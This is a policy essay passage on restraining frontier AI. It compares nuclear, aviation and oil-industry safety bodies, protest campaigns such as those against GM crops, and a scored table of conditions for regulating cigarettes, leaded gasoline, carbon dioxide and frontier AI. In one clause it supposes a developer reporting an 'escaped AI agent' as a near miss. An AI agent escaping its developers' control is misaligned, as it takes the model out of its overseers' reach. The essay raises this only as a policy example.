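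Coal power kills roughly 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. Nuclear power kills far fewer than one, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. If coal plants replace 20 terawatt-hours of nuclear power a year, about 500 more people die annually. Supporters of the nuclear phase-out reply that past deaths don't capture the risk of a worse accident or the burden of nuclear waste, and that wind and solar power eventually replaced much of the lost electricity.

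Voters readily blame a regulator for a nuclear accident, but few blame it for the pollution from a coal plant that ran in place of a nuclear one. AI regulators would face the same imbalance. A disaster caused by a model they had approved would be obvious, but nobody could identify the patients who died waiting for a drug that a rejected model might have helped develop.

### When voluntary safety bodies worked

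The nuclear industry also shows that companies can police each other. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every nuclear utility belongs to it. Its inspectors, who include employees of other utilities, visit each plant and give it a confidential grade. Chief executives then have to answer each other's questions about the results.

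Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, calls the success of this system surprising. The utilities had a strong common interest in safety, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against them all. Poor grades also cost money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) explains that INPO's inspections influence the premiums plants pay to the industry's mutual insurer, and that federal regulators provide a further check. A disaster at one AI developer would likewise hurt the reputations of the others.

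Ellis, who used to run INPO, doubts that other industries can easily copy it. Nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report.

The oil industry's attempt to copy INPO is discouraging. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a national commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling. Oil Change International's *API is Compromised Says Deepwater Report* quotes the commission's warning that the American Petroleum Institute's record of lobbying against safety rules made it unsuitable for "a self-policing function". The institute still set up the industry's new safety center within its own organization.

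Aviation had a public target as well as a voluntary body. Matthews (2007) recounts in *A Stellar CAST* that a White House commission called in February 1997 for the rate of fatal airline accidents to fall by 80% within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers and officials formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to identify the main dangers and agree on remedies. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, reports in *Out Front on Airline Safety* that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. Better aircraft and equipment probably contributed too. FAA inspectors still check whether airlines have dealt with the dangers the team identifies.

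Airlines also share reports of near misses through MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that removes the companies' names. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* recommends a similar system for AI. It contrasts the airlines' success with a federal program for sharing information about cyberattacks, which many companies joined but few used to share anything valuable.

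Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied aviation and nuclear power and concluded that voluntary bodies could help make frontier AI safer. Reporting near misses seems the easiest practice to copy, because a developer can describe an escaped AI agent without revealing how it trained the model. But the nuclear body, INPO, and its aviation counterpart aimed to make existing plants and aircraft safer, and neither had to persuade its members to delay a better product.

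### Have campaigners ever stopped a profitable technology?

In *The Coming Wave*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman argues that useful general-purpose technologies always spread eventually. Harrison replies that this can take a long time. The Ottoman Empire did without its own printing press until 1727, almost three centuries after Gutenberg. Harrison adds that even a short delay to AI might be valuable. He also thinks electricity and printing are poor comparisons, because individual inventors developed them, while a few very large companies build frontier AI.

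Harrison looked at six kinds of technology that campaigners had opposed and estimated how much protest raised the probability of each restraint.

| Restraint | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tougher British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment related to dimming sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new approvals of genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
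| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons program | 1–15 |

With an effect of 10 to 30 percentage points, an outcome that had a 50% chance without protests would have a 60% to 80% chance with them. These are rough personal estimates by Harrison, who spent only two to five hours on most cases and has taken part in AI protests. Harrison revised the original method after a reader pointed out that it exaggerated the effect by treating each restraint as certain once people had protested.

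The choice of cases is also biased, because Harrison looked for technologies that protest might have helped to restrain. The survey can therefore show that campaigns sometimes work, but not how often. Another reader objected that none of these industries could spend as much on lobbying as AI companies might, and that governments considered them less important than AI for economic competition. Harrison answered that Germany's energy companies failed to keep their reactors open, even though they stood to earn an extra €73 billion by doing so.

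Genetically modified crops are probably the closest match to AI. *Go Mobilize*, Harrison's longer study of the campaign against them, notes that the crops were profitable and backed by powerful companies, and that no disaster had shown them to be dangerous. European opinion turned against them between 1996 and 1999, helped by unrelated news about mad cow disease and Dolly, the cloned sheep. Campaigners talked more about injustice than about risk, and farmers, consumer groups and religious organizations joined them.

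The campaign shows that voters can stop a profitable technology without waiting for a catastrophe. They weren't necessarily right to do so, and scientists have since found no greater danger to health in the approved crops than in ordinary ones. Europe could also act alone, because its farmers could keep growing conventional crops whatever American farmers planted.

### How the four cases compare

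The table scores each case from 0 (poor) to 2 (good) on the five conditions for effective restraint. The scores for cigarettes, gasoline and carbon dioxide reflect the period when governments adopted their main limits. The scores for AI are for a limit on the pace of new models, not a ban on existing ones. All the scores are judgments, and a total would wrongly weight the conditions equally. High scores don't guarantee quick action, since strong measures against smoking took decades.

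| Condition | Cigarettes | Leaded gasoline | Carbon dioxide | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody can show the harm | **2:** Studies compared smokers with non-smokers | **1:** The EPA acted on good but incomplete evidence | **2:** Measured warming matches the forecasts | **1:** Some harms have happened, but the worst are forecasts |
| Users have a substitute | **1:** Smokers need no replacement, but quitting is hard | **2:** Unleaded gasoline did the same job | **1:** Clean alternatives exist, but switching is often expensive | **1:** Current models remain, but some benefits arrive later |
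| Few firms or supply points need controlling | **2:** Four companies made most American cigarettes | **2:** Regulators had to check only a few hundred refineries | **1:** Fuel suppliers are easier to control than users, but many countries have them | **2:** A few developers depend on one main chipmaker, though published models escape control |
| Inspectors can check compliance | **2:** Packs, shops and bars are easy to inspect | **2:** Laboratories can measure lead in fuel | **2:** Records of fuel sales reveal most emissions | **1:** Large data centers are visible, but their work is not |
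| Those outside cannot take the gains | **2:** Quitters benefit whatever smokers abroad do | **2:** Children benefit even if other countries keep using lead | **0:** Other countries share the benefit without paying, and factories can move | **0:** A rival that continues can take the customers and the lead |
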